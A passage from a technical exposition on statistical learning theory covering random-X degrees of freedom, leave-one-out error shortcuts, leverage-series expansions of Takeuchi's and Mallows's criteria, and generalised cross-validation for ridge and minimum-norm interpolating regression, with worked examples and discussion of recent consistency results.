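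Luan and colleagues also redrew a double-descent curve with their complexity measure on the horizontal axis. The parts below and above the threshold became two similar U-shaped curves over a comparable range of complexity. They argue that ordinary and minimum-norm least squares are better seen as two procedures than as one family. This makes the second descent easier to explain, but their measure is built from test variance, so it will naturally track test error.

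### Experiments with random-X degrees of freedom

Patil and colleagues first tested their measure, random-X degrees of freedom, on 100 observations from a mildly nonlinear function with noise variance 0.16. They fitted minimum-norm least squares to the first $p$ of 300 inputs, ordered from most to least important, and averaged the results over 500 simulated datasets with 1000 test points each. Classical degrees of freedom rose to 100 at $p=100$ and stayed there, while the intrinsic version of the random-X measure fell again beyond $p=100$. The model with the lowest test error was overparameterised but had relatively low random-X degrees of freedom.

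The pattern extends beyond linear rules to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In a simulation with 2000 observations of 50 inputs, a single tree was grown until it fitted the data exactly, and then more trees were added. The test error peaked near the point of exact fit. Both random-X measures fell as trees were added and generally stayed far below 2000, the classical value.

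For the lasso with 200 observations, the classical degrees of freedom equal the average number of nonzero coefficients. With 30 inputs, of which ten mattered, the intrinsic version matched this count. With 300 inputs, of which 100 mattered, the intrinsic version fell further below the count as the lasso kept more inputs. The emergent version started above the count and dropped below it at roughly 100 nonzero coefficients. At that point the lasso recovered only about half of the relevant inputs, so missed signal made up a large part of the lasso's optimism.

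A method with more degrees of freedom can predict better than a different method with fewer. In simulations with 200 observations and 100 inputs, Patil and colleagues tuned ridge regression, nearest neighbours and random forests for the lowest test error. On data from a linear function, ridge regression predicted best but had far more emergent degrees of freedom than nearest neighbours. On data designed to favour random forests, the forest predicted best and had the most emergent degrees of freedom of the three.

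### What the new measure leaves open

A model's emergent degrees of freedom depend heavily on its training error. With 100 measurements, $\mu=2$ and $\lambda=1$, the generalising interpolator has a test error of 1.010 and a training error of zero, so its optimism is 1.010 and it has about 38 emergent degrees of freedom. The ordinary mean gives almost the same prediction at every new input and has almost the same test error, 1.01, but its training error is 0.99, so it has about one degree of freedom.

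An interpolating model has zero training error, so its optimism equals its test error, which is at least $\sigma^2$. It therefore has at least about 38 degrees of freedom when $n=100$, and the minimum is $0.38n$ for large $n$. Patil and colleagues state in an appendix that the intrinsic degrees of freedom of minimum-norm least squares tend to zero as $p/n$ grows, but their calculation omits the noise in the new responses, which their theorem includes.

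The matching least-squares model predicts less well than the generalising interpolator. With 38 parameters and 100 observations, it has a training error of 0.62 and a test error of 1.62. The gap is about the same as the interpolator's, but both errors are about 0.6 higher. Degrees of freedom express the gap between training and test error as a number of parameters, so we still need the training error to recover the test error.

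Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that two random-X measures, one by Patil and colleagues and one by Alicia Curth and colleagues, are in effect defined through test error. They therefore find it unsurprising that these measures peak at the interpolation threshold, where the test error diverges. Their alternative uses only the features, the vectors that a model computes from its inputs. It is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. The measure is 0 when all inputs produce parallel vectors, which leaves the model little freedom, and 1 when the vectors are perpendicular.

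For a linear model with $p$ independent standard normal inputs, this measure is $1-1/p$. It rises steadily with $p$, giving 0.991, 0.997 and 0.999 for our three models, whose test errors are 12.13, 1.67 and 1.34. We can compute it without any responses, but it does not depend on the sample size $n$, so it cannot locate a peak at $p=n$. It describes the model's flexibility before fitting, not the gap between a fitted model's training and test errors.

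The objection about circularity is correct for estimation, because to compute the emergent degrees of freedom of a real model, we must first estimate its test error, for instance by cross-validation, and subtract the training error. The measure can then help us compare models, but it can't supply the correction to training error that we were looking for. The intrinsic version needs only artificial noise and new inputs, so it contains no information about the signal the model misses.

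We also need the noise variance, which we cannot estimate from an interpolating model's residuals. Patil and colleagues suggest estimating it with the lowest test error among all the models tried. In the example with $p=300$, suppose the best alternative is to predict zero, with a test error of 1.25. Using 1.25 in place of the true variance of 1 lowers the emergent degrees of freedom from 53 to 46, even though the model and its test error are unchanged.

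## Correcting the training error by leaving out one observation at a time

Random-X degrees of freedom cannot correct the training error, because we need the test error to compute them. We can compute leave-one-out error from the training data alone. We remove one observation, fit the model to the other $n-1$, compute the loss on the one we removed, and average these losses over all $n$ observations. Both the input and the response of each removed observation are new to the model that predicts it, so the average estimates random-X error. The average's expected value equals the expected test error of a model fitted to $n-1$ observations.

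For many linear methods, we can calculate the leave-one-out error from the residuals and leverages of a single fit, without the $n$ extra fits. Expanding the result in powers of the leverage shows which part of it the classical corrections include.

### One fit instead of n

Let $\hat y_{(i)}$ be the prediction at $x_i$ from the model fitted without observation $i$. The ordinary residual is $r_i=y_i-\hat y_i$, the left-out residual is $\tilde r_i=y_i-\hat y_{(i)}$, and the leverage is $h_i=H_{ii}$.

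The shortcut requires a refitting condition, which is that replacing $y_i$ with $\hat y_{(i)}$ and fitting the model to all $n$ observations gives the same model as leaving observation $i$ out. Least squares satisfies it because the left-out fit already minimises the squared error on the other observations and has no error on the replaced one. Ridge regression satisfies it too, if we add the same penalty to the sum of squared errors in both fits.

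The hat matrix is the same for any responses, so we can apply it to the altered ones:

$$\hat y_{(i)}=\sum_{j\ne i}H_{ij}y_j+h_i\hat y_{(i)}=\hat y_i-h_iy_i+h_i\hat y_{(i)}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Sakata states this formula for any linear rule, but the proof uses the refitting condition, which some linear rules violate. One example is the rule that averages the five nearest responses, including the point's own. The leverage is 1/5, and the formula compares $y_i$ with the mean of the other four. Removing the observation and reapplying the rule would instead bring a new fifth neighbour into the average. With only one neighbour, the residual is 0 and the leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0, although the nearest remaining response is a usable prediction.

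For the mean of ten measurements, every leverage is 0.1 and the expected training error is 0.9. The expected leave-one-out error is $0.9/0.9^2=1.11$, which is the test error of a mean of nine measurements.

The formula also accounts for the excess variance that Mallows's correction omits. If the true function is linear, $r_i$ has variance $\sigma^2(1-h_i)$ under least squares, so $\tilde r_i^2$ has mean $\sigma^2/(1-h_i)$. Averaging over normally distributed inputs gives $\sigma^2(n-2)/(n-p-2)$, which is the exact test error of a model fitted to $n-1$ observations. With $n=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, this is 2.04 at $p=50$ and 12.25 at $p=90$, compared with 2.02 and 11.0 for models fitted to all 100 observations. Leaving out one observation therefore increases the test error only slightly, except near the interpolation threshold. Unlike Mallows's correction, the formula does not require the noise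 variance.

An estimate that is right on average could still vary too much to be useful. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Leave-one-out Cross Validation*, proved that the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out error and the fitted model's test error is at most a constant divided by $n$, even when $p$ grows in proportion to $n$. The mean squared error of an average over $n$ independent test observations would shrink at the same rate. Their theorem covers many losses and penalties, including the lasso's, but assumes normal inputs and a penalty that includes a ridge term.

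### Expanding in the leverage

Squaring the left-out residual and expanding gives

$$\tilde r_i^2=\frac{r_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}=r_i^2\,(1+2h_i+3h_i^2+4h_i^3+\cdots).$$

When the leave-one-out error is expanded and averaged over observations, the leading term is the training error and the next is Takeuchi's correction, with its matrices estimated from the training data. For squared error, the estimated curvature is $2X^TX/n$ and the estimated gradient variance is the average of $4r_i^2x_ix_i^T$, so the correction is $\frac2n\sum_ih_ir_i^2$. Takeuchi's criterion for least squares is therefore the leave-one-out error cut off after the first-order term.

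Suppose that $p=n/2$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $n$ is large, so that every leverage is close to 0.5. The training error is 0.5 and the test error is 2. Keeping terms in the series up to order 0, 1, 2 and 3 in $h$ gives estimates of 0.5, 1.0, 1.375 and 1.625. Mallows's estimate is 1.5, higher than the first-order value of 1.0, because it multiplies $2h$ by the true noise variance, 1, rather than by the average squared residual, 0.5.

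To come within 1% of the full sum, we need terms up to second order when $h=0.1$, ninth order when $h=0.5$ and 62nd order when $h=0.9$.

We can also obtain the series by removing an observation gradually. Reduce the weight of observation $i$ in the least-squares fit from 1 to $1-t$. Its residual becomes

$$\frac{r_i}{1-th_i}=r_i\,(1+th_i+t^2h_i^2+\cdots),$$

and $t=1$ removes it completely. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, developed such Taylor series in the data weights, to any order, for models whose fitted parameters depend smoothly on the weights.

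The first-order version is the basis of influence functions, which are commonly used to estimate how particular training data affect a model. For least squares, it predicts that removing observation $i$ changes the prediction at $x_i$ by $h_ir_i$, while the true change is $h_ir_i/(1-h_i)$. The estimate is therefore half the true change when $h_i=0.5$ and a tenth of it when $h_i=0.9$. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports the same bias in models such as logistic regression when the number of parameters is at least proportional to the number of samples. The paper's rescaled version takes little more compute and predicted the effect of removing samples significantly better on a range of real datasets.

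### Expanding from the left-out fit

The same gap has a much shorter expansion if we start from the left-out residual. Since $r_i=(1-h_i)\tilde r_i$,

$$\tilde r_i^2-r_i^2=\tilde r_i^2\,(2h_i-h_i^2).$$

This expansion has only two terms because squared error is quadratic in the prediction. Adding observation $i$ to the fit moves the prediction at $x_i$ towards $y_i$ by $h_i\tilde r_i$. If the loss kept falling at its initial slope, it would fall by $2h_i\tilde r_i^2$. But the slope flattens as the prediction approaches $y_i$, so the loss falls by $h_i^2\tilde r_i^2$ less, which makes the second-order term negative. The first-order term overstates the gap for any convex loss, since a convex function lies above its tangent.

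With $p=n/2$ and $\tilde r_i^2$ averaging 2, the first-order term is 2 and the second-order term is −0.5. Together they give the correct gap of 1.5.

This expansion saves less work than it seems to, because to get $\tilde r_i$ from a single fit we must divide by $1-h_i$, and that division already sums every order of the longer series.

### What Takeuchi's criterion assumes

We can now locate the errors in Takeuchi's criterion by deriving it from the leave-one-out error, as Sakata does for general likelihoods. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the total loss plus a penalty on all the data, and let $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ do so without observation $i$. At $\hat\theta_{(i)}$, the gradients of the penalty and of the other observations' losses cancel, so the gradient of the full objective is $\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta_{(i)})$. At $\hat\theta$ it is zero. Let $J$ be the curvature of the full objective divided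 by $n$. If the change in the fit is small enough for a first-order expansion, and the curvature is the same at both fits, then

$$\hat\theta_{(i)}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1nJ^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta_{(i)}).$$

Expanding the loss on observation $i$ to first order as well, we get

$$\ell(z_i,\hat\theta_{(i)})-\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta_{(i)})^TJ^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta_{(i)}).$$

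The average over observations is $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}\tilde K)/n$, where $\tilde K$ is the gradient variance computed at the fits that each leave out one observation. Takeuchi's criterion instead uses the gradient variance at $\hat\theta$. The derivation therefore assumes that leaving out an observation changes the fit only slightly and doesn't change the curvature or the gradient variance.

For squared error the curvature is constant, so only the other two assumptions can fail. Assuming unchanged gradient variance causes the larger error as $p$ grows. Each gradient is proportional to a residual, so replacing $\tilde r_i$ with $r_i$ multiplies the correction by $(1-h_i)^2$, which is 0.25 at $h_i=0.5$ and 0.01 at $h_i=0.9$. Assuming a small change drops the term $-h_i^2\tilde r_i^2$, which is at most half the size of the first-order term.

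The two errors have opposite signs. When $p=n/2$, the true gap is 1.5, but Takeuchi's correction is only 0.5. Using the left-out gradients raises the correction to 2, and including the second-order term lowers it to 1.5. If we kept Takeuchi's gradients and added only a second-order term of the same form, $-h_i^2r_i^2$, the correction would fall to 0.375, further from the true gap.

With other losses, the curvature can change as well. The derivation also requires $J$ to be invertible, and it is not in mixture models, matrix factorisation or deep neural networks.

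### Sakata's corrections for penalised regression

Sakata removed these assumptions one at a time and tested the resulting corrections on simulated data. The left-out predictions come from generalised approximate message passing, an iterative fitting algorithm designed for inputs that are nearly uncorrelated. Alongside each fitted value it computes a quantity $s_i$, which measures how far observation $i$ can pull its own prediction. For squared error,

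$$\hat y_{(i)}\approx\hat y_i-s_i(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

The quantity $s_i/(1+s_i)$ takes the place of the leverage in the shortcut, and it is available even for methods without a hat matrix. If the algorithm does not converge, we can fit the model another way and obtain $s_i$ by inverting the curvature matrix once.

The ridge simulations had 200 observations and between 1 and 3000 independent normal inputs. The signal and the noise each had variance 1, the penalty $\lambda$ was 1 or 0.01, and Sakata averaged the results over 100 datasets. Sakata also derived large-sample formulas with the replica method. Combining these for ridge regression gives

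$$\text{test error}=\frac{\sigma^2+b^2\lambda^2s^2}{1-(n/p)h^2},\qquad h=\frac s{1+s},$$

where $b^2$ is the signal variance, each input has variance $1/p$, and $s$ is the positive solution of $\lambda s^2+(n/p+\lambda-1)s-1=0$. The training error is $(1-h)^2$ times the test error.

The table gives the values of these formulas for $n=200$ and $\lambda=0.01$. The last two columns add the expansion from the left-out fit to the training error.

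| $p$ | Training error | Takeuchi's estimate | Mallows's estimate | Left-out fit, first order | Left-out fit, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.14 | 1.86 | 10.13 | 5.57 |
| 400 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.96 | 4.76 | 2.43 |

The last column equals the test error. At $p=200$, the gap between training and test error is 5.52. Takeuchi's correction accounts for less than 2% of this gap and Mallows's for a third. Mallows's estimate is still correct for fixed-X error, which is what it is designed to estimate. The first-order correction from the left-out fit is 10.08, nearly twice the gap, and the second-order term subtracts the excess of 4.56.

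A heavier penalty makes all of these errors smaller. With $\lambda=1$ and $p=200$, the gap is 1.00, Takeuchi's correction is 0.47 and Mallows's is 0.76. The first-order correction from the left-out fit is 1.24, and the second-order term subtracts 0.24. The classical corrections are still too small when $p$ is larger. At $p=3000$ the gap is 1.46, while Takeuchi's correction is 0.50 and Mallows's is 0.98.

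In the simulations, the second-order estimate closely matched the random-X gap at every size, including the peak near $p=n$ at $\lambda=0.01$. Neither classical criterion showed this peak, but the first-order correction from the left-out fit did, although it was too high when $p$ was large. For ridge regression, the second-order formula is an algebraic identity given the left-out residuals, so the match mainly confirms that the algorithm computed those residuals accurately.

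The elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, has no exact shortcut, so the simulations with it are a stronger test. Sakata used 200 observations of 400 inputs, with either a tenth or all of the true coefficients nonzero, and varied the lasso penalty. The criterion equivalent to Takeuchi's was too low when the fit kept many inputs, but the second-order estimate again matched the random-X gap well.

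The match was worse for inputs that broke the algorithm's assumptions. Sakata tested correlated inputs and input matrices with a tenth of their singular values set to zero. When $p$ was large relative to $n$, the second-order estimate exceeded the leave-one-out gap. The algorithm uses the same $s_i$ with and without observation $i$, which is accurate only for nearly uncorrelated inputs. Recomputing $s_i$ for the left-out fit, from the inverse of the full curvature matrix, made the estimates much more accurate. For ridge regression, this is the same as using the true leverages, which gives the exact shortcut.

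### Coefficients that switch on or off

With the lasso and the elastic net, removing an observation can change which coefficients are nonzero, and the fit then no longer depends smoothly on the data. Sakata's calculation, like most fast approximations, keeps the same coefficients nonzero as in the full fit.

In practice this set does change, yet the approximations remain accurate. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why for penalties that set single coefficients or small groups of them to zero. When $p$ grows in proportion to $n$, removing one observation switches at most about $\sqrt n$ groups between zero and nonzero, up to a logarithmic factor. The best earlier bound was about $n^{11/12}$, which grows almost as fast as $n$.

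As a result, keeping the nonzero set fixed changes the leave-one-out error by at most about $1/\sqrt n$ on average, up to a logarithmic factor. This is close to the sampling error of the leave-one-out error, so the approximation loses little accuracy. Lin and colleagues allow correlated inputs and non-normal noise. Bellec (2025), in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference I*, had already proved that the approximation is consistent for penalties with kinks, using a different method that assumes normal inputs and a strongly convex objective.

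### Summing the series for other losses

With a loss that is not quadratic, the expansion from the left-out fit continues beyond second order. Sakata considers losses of the form $a(\theta)-\theta y$, where $\theta=x^T\beta$ is the linear predictor. For logistic regression $\theta$ is the log-odds, $a(\theta)=\log(1+e^\theta)$, and the derivative $a'(\theta)$ is the predicted probability. Let $\theta_{(i)}$ be the left-out value at $x_i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which adding the observation changes it. The gap is

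$$\big(y_i-a'(\theta_{(i)})\big)\delta_i-\tfrac12a''(\theta_{(i)})\delta_i^2-\tfrac16a'''(\theta_{(i)})\delta_i^3-\cdots$$

Sakata sums the whole series in closed form:

$$y_i\delta_i-\big[a(\theta_{(i)}+\delta_i)-a(\theta_{(i)})\big].$$

The correction for observation $i$ is the loss at the left-out prediction minus the loss at the fitted one. Once we have $\theta_{(i)}$, we can evaluate the loss there directly, without the expansion. The remaining error comes from estimating $\theta_{(i)}$.

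Sakata estimates it from one fit using $\delta_i=s_i\,(y_i-a'(\hat\theta_i))$, where $\hat\theta_i$ is the fitted log-odds. This formula allows the curvature of observation $i$'s own loss to change between the two fits, but treats the curvature of the other losses as fixed. That is reasonable because removing one observation barely changes the other predictions.

Suppose an observation has label 1, its fitted log-odds are 1, and $s_i=2$. The fitted probability is 0.731, so $\delta_i=2\times0.269=0.538$ and the left-out log-odds are 0.462. The loss is 0.313 at the fitted value and 0.489 at the left-out one, a gap of 0.175. Takeuchi's correction, which uses the fitted value, estimates this gap as 0.104. Expanding from the left-out fit gives 0.208 to first order, 0.174 to second order and 0.175 to third order.

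Sakata simulated logistic regression with independent inputs and a ridge penalty of 0.01. The summed series agreed well with both the leave-one-out errors found by refitting and the theoretical test error at every ratio of $p$ to $n$ tried.

### When the leverage series converges

The series $1+2h_i+3h_i^2+\cdots$ converges only if $h_i$ is below 1. Sakata proved the same condition for a related series, with different coefficients, that leads to the functional variance, a Bayesian counterpart of Takeuchi's correction. If the leverages differ, the largest must be below 1 for the series to converge for every observation. When the inputs are independent and the sample is large, all leverages are close to the degrees of freedom divided by $n$, so for the lasso the series converges if fewer than $n$ coefficients are nonzero.

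Sakata concludes that the series diverges for $p>n$ when the ridge penalty tends to zero. The proof assumes that the average leverage is $p/n$ even when $p>n$, which would make it larger than 1. But with a positive ridge penalty, every leverage is below 1 and approaches 1 as the penalty tends to zero. The series therefore converges for every positive penalty, but more slowly as the penalty shrinks. With 200 observations, 400 inputs and $\lambda=0.01$, the leverage is 0.981, and we need about 340 orders to come within 1% of the test error. With $\lambda=0.0001$, we need about 33,000.

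Takahashi derived a general expansion of the gap. Its first-order term becomes a Bayesian criterion of the same kind when averages over new data are replaced by averages over the training data. He found it difficult to obtain useful bounds on the higher-order terms, so we cannot tell from the expansion how many of them are enough.

### At an exact fit

In the example with 400 inputs, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the average squared residual from about 0.0009 to 0.0000001. The factor $1/(1-h)^2$ rises from 2700 to 25 million, so the leave-one-out error, which is the product of the two, only changes from 2.43 to 2.50.

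When $\lambda$ reaches zero, the model fits the training data exactly. Every residual is 0 and every leverage $h_i$ is 1, so dividing the residual by $1-h_i$ gives 0/0 instead of the leave-one-out residual $\tilde r_i$. Refitting without each observation still gives a leave-one-out error, and the expansion from the left-out fit still holds, with a gap of $\tilde r_i^2$ because $h_i=1$.

Truncating the leverage series doesn't avoid the problem. When the leverage is 1, the series to order $k$ multiplies each squared residual by $1+2+\cdots+(k+1)$. This factor is finite and the squared residual is zero, so the estimated test error is zero at every order.

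## How well cross-validation measures the gap for interpolating models

The leave-one-out shortcut divides each residual by one minus its leverage, which gives 0/0 at an exact fit. The shortcut does work for ridge regression with any positive penalty. As the penalty goes to zero, the residual and one minus the leverage go to zero at the same rate, so their ratio has a limit. That limit is the left-out residual of the minimum-norm fit, and we can compute it without refitting.

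### Taking the penalty to zero

Let $K=XX^T$, the $n\times n$ matrix of inner products between the training input vectors, and suppose that $K$ has an inverse, which requires $p\ge n$. We can write the ridge hat matrix as $K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Subtracting it from the identity leaves $\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, so

$$r_i=\lambda\,[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y]_i,\qquad 1-h_i=\lambda\,[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{ii}.$$

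The factor $\lambda$ cancels from the ratio, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero we get

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derived this formula in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). It also holds for kernel regression, which replaces the inner product of two inputs with another positive definite measure of their similarity. If the model has an unpenalised intercept, we first centre the rows and columns of $K$ and then use pseudoinverses.

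Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, find it interesting that the limit still contains information about prediction when the training error is zero. This information is in the relative sizes of the residuals. For small $\lambda$ the residuals are approximately $\lambda K^{-1}y$, so they all vanish at the same rate and their proportions approach those of $K^{-1}y$. The minimum-norm coefficients are $X^TK^{-1}y$, so the entries of $K^{-1}y$ are also the weights with which the fit combines the training inputs.

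Two observations are enough to check the formula. Let the inputs be $x_1=(1,1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$, with responses 1 and 0. Then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}y=\begin{pmatrix}2/3\\-1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both diagonal entries of $K^{-1}$ are 2/3, so the left-out residuals are 1 and −1/2. The leave-one-out error is $(1+0.25)/2=0.625$, although the model has zero training error.

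When we refit without the first observation, the only remaining response is 0, so the minimum-norm coefficients are zero, the prediction at $x_1$ is 0 and the residual is 1. When we refit without the second observation instead, the minimum-norm solution to $x_1^T\beta=1$ is $\beta=x_1/2$. It predicts 1/2 at $x_2$, where the response is 0, so the residual is −1/2.

The formula also works for the interpolating model that we built from ten measurements and very many irrelevant inputs. For this model, $K$ is close to $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is now the total variance of the irrelevant inputs. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$, the expected leave-one-out error is 1.13, which is close to the test error of 1.116, while Mallows's estimate was 2.

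### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Grace Wahba and colleagues introduced in the late 1970s, replaces each leverage in the shortcut with the average leverage $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{GCV}=\frac{\text{training error}}{(1-\bar h)^2}=\text{training error}\times(1+2\bar h+3\bar h^2+\cdots).$$

GCV divides the training error by $(1-\bar h)^2$, where $\bar h$ is the mean leverage, and this includes every order of the leverage series. GCV equals the leave-one-out error when all leverages are equal, but it can be too low when they differ. Suppose we fit a correct linear model by least squares, and half the observations have leverage 0.2 and half have 0.8. The expected squared residuals are $0.8\sigma^2$ in the first half and $0.2\sigma^2$ in the second, so the expected training error is $0.5\sigma^2$ and the expected GCV is $2\sigma^2$. The expected leave-one-out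 error is the average of $\sigma^2/0.8$ and $\sigma^2/0.2$, or about $3.1\sigma^2$.

At an exact fit, GCV has a limit too:

$$\mathrm{GCV}(0)=\frac{\frac1n\|K^{-1}y\|^2}{\big(\frac1n\mathrm{tr}\,K^{-1}\big)^2}.$$

In the two-point example, GCV is again 0.625. All leverages are 1 at an exact fit, but this no longer guarantees that GCV and leave-one-out agree. Their agreement depends on how fast each leverage approaches 1 as the ridge penalty goes to zero, which is determined by the diagonal entries of $K^{-1}$. Shortening the second input to $(0,1,0)$ changes these entries to 1 and 2. The left-out residuals are still 1 and −1/2, so the leave-one-out estimate stays at 0.625, but GCV falls to 0.444.

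For independent standard normal inputs, the reciprocal of each diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$ has a chi-squared distribution with $p-n+1$ degrees of freedom, by the argument we used for the test error. With 100 observations, the reciprocal's standard deviation is 10% of its mean at $p=300$ and 43% at $p=110$, so the assumption that the diagonal entries are equal is much less accurate near the interpolation threshold.

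For such inputs, we can check the GCV limit against the test error we calculated earlier. Let the true function be linear, with signal variance $b^2$. No direction in input space is special, so in expectation we can replace $yy^T$ with $(b^2/p)K+\sigma^2I$. Then

$$\mathrm{GCV}(0)\approx\frac{b^2}{p}\cdot\frac{n}{\mathrm{tr}\,K^{-1}}+\sigma^2\,\frac{n\,\mathrm{tr}\,K^{-2}}{(\mathrm{tr}\,K^{-1})^2}.$$

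When $n$ and $p$ are large, $\mathrm{tr}\,K^{-1}$ is about $n/(p-n)$ and $\mathrm{tr}\,K^{-2}$ about $np/(p-n)^3$. Substituting gives

$$\mathrm{GCV}(0)\approx b^2\Big(1-\frac np\Big)+\sigma^2\,\frac p{p-n},$$

which is the large-sample test error of the minimum-norm fit. The first term is the missed signal, and the second is the new response's noise plus the fitted noise. Unlike Mallows's correction, GCV does not require the noise variance.

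### Conditions for consistency

An estimate is consistent if its difference from the fitted model's test error goes to zero as the sample grows. Choosing a penalty by minimising GCV requires GCV to be accurate at all the penalties in a range at once, which consistency at each separate penalty doesn't guarantee. If GCV is within $\epsilon$ of the test error at every penalty in the range, the penalty that minimises GCV has a test error at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest in that range. The theorems below therefore concern uniform consistency, which means that the largest difference between GCV and the test error over the range goes to zero as the sample grows.

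Hastie and colleagues proved that GCV and leave-one-out error converge to the test error, uniformly over a range of penalties, as $p/n$ tends to a constant. The proof assumes independent inputs of equal variance and true coefficients drawn at random with no preferred direction. The range excludes a penalty of zero, so the theorem does not cover interpolating models, although Hastie and colleagues derived the formula for them.

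Patil and colleagues (2021) allowed correlated inputs and any fixed coefficient vector of bounded length. They mainly assumed a linear true function, inputs that are linear mixtures of independent variables with slightly more than four finite moments, and a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues stay between two positive constants. The range of penalties can include zero when $p/n$ does not tend to 1, and some negative values. A negative penalty lengthens the coefficient vector, which helps when the minimum-norm fit shrinks the signal too much. In their simulation with 6,000 observations of 12,000 inputs, both estimates followed the test error closely over a range that included negative penalties.

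This proof has a gap. Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, show that a lemma the 2021 proof adapts from earlier work is false as stated. Under the lemma, an average of $n$ random terms should tend to zero. In their counterexample, all $n$ terms equal the same random sign, so the average is always 1 or −1. They say the 2021 proof needs further justification, but do not claim that the theorem is false.

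Their own theorem shows that, for a linear true function, the largest difference between GCV and the test error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ over any fixed range of positive penalties. The theorem requires only four finite moments of the inputs and allows $p/n$ to be close to 1. But the penalty must stay away from zero, so the theorem again does not cover exact fits. Neither does the leave-one-out bound of Zou and colleagues, whose constant depends on the strength of the ridge term.

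Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, do include zero penalty, and their bound holds at finite sample sizes, even with infinitely many features. They bound the relative error, the largest value of $|\mathrm{GCV}/\text{test error}-1|$ over penalties from zero up to a maximum. For this they order the directions in feature space by variance, $\xi_1\ge\xi_2\ge\cdots$, and split them after the first $m$. The leading directions must meet a condition on how strongly their quadratic forms fluctuate. The rest must be so numerous that their part of $K$ is close to a multiple of the identity, which makes them act like a ridge penalty even when we set none. In particular,

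$$\frac{\xi_{m+1}+\xi_{m+2}+\cdots}{\xi_{m+1}}$$

must be much larger than $n$. If the features are well behaved and the directions beyond the $n^2$-th hold a fixed share of the total variance, the relative error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors.

This covers models like the one with ten measurements and very many irrelevant inputs. It doesn't cover 300 inputs of equal variance and 100 observations, because the ratio is at most $3n$ and the bound is not small. The 2021 theorem is still the general one for that case, and our calculation for normal inputs supports its conclusion.

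All the GCV theorems above, except the kernel theorem, assume that the true function is linear in the inputs. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) requires only that the mean squared misfit of the best linear predictor tends to zero. One example adds a spike of height $p$ that occurs with probability $1/p^3$. Its mean square, $1/p$, tends to zero, but its fourth moment, $p$, is too large for an earlier theorem on nonlinear functions. The result allows zero and negative penalties, but its proof reuses parts of the 2021 analysis, so it may need the same repair. In simulations with 100 observations and up to 4,000 inputs, ridge regression predicted about as well with the penalty chosen by GCV as with the best possible penalty.

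The individual left-out residuals are useful, as well as their average. *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani, 2022) extended both methods to estimate the full distribution of a ridge model's errors on new data.

### Early stopping breaks GCV

Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero coefficients, also converges to the minimum-norm fit. After any number of steps, its fitted values are a fixed matrix times the responses, so we can compute an average leverage and apply GCV. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, proved that the resulting estimate of test error is inconsistent at almost every stopping time, even when the true function is linear and the inputs are independent standard normals.

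The shortcut fails because early-stopped descent violates the refitting condition. Suppose we run 50 steps without observation $i$, replace $y_i$ with the resulting prediction at $x_i$, and then refit with 50 steps on all $n$ observations. In the early steps of the refit, the prediction at $x_i$ has not yet reached that value, so observation $i$ still changes the coefficients, and the final model differs from the one fitted without it.

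In the two-point example, the ratio $r_i/(1-h_i)$ tends to 1 for the first observation and −1 for the second as training continues, so GCV tends to 1. When we approach the same final model through ridge regression, GCV tends to 0.625. The GCV value for an exact fit therefore depends on how we approach it.

The discrepancy can be far larger. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $s$, ridge regression leaves a fraction $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$ of the response unfitted. For small $\lambda$, these fractions stay in fixed proportion to one another. Under gradient descent, the unfitted fractions shrink exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$, so eventually almost all of the residual lies along the eigenvector $u$ with the smallest eigenvalue. GCV then tends to $n(u^Ty)^2$, which grows with the sample size.

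Patil and colleagues illustrated this with 3,000 observations of 6,000 inputs, a signal variance of 25 and a noise variance of 1. GCV moved far from the test error as training went on, while leave-one-out error stayed accurate. With unlimited training, GCV's limit, $n(u^Ty)^2$, averages about 9,400 in this setting. The paper gives the limiting test error as $b^2+\sigma^2$, or 26, but the test error of the minimum-norm fit is 14.5.

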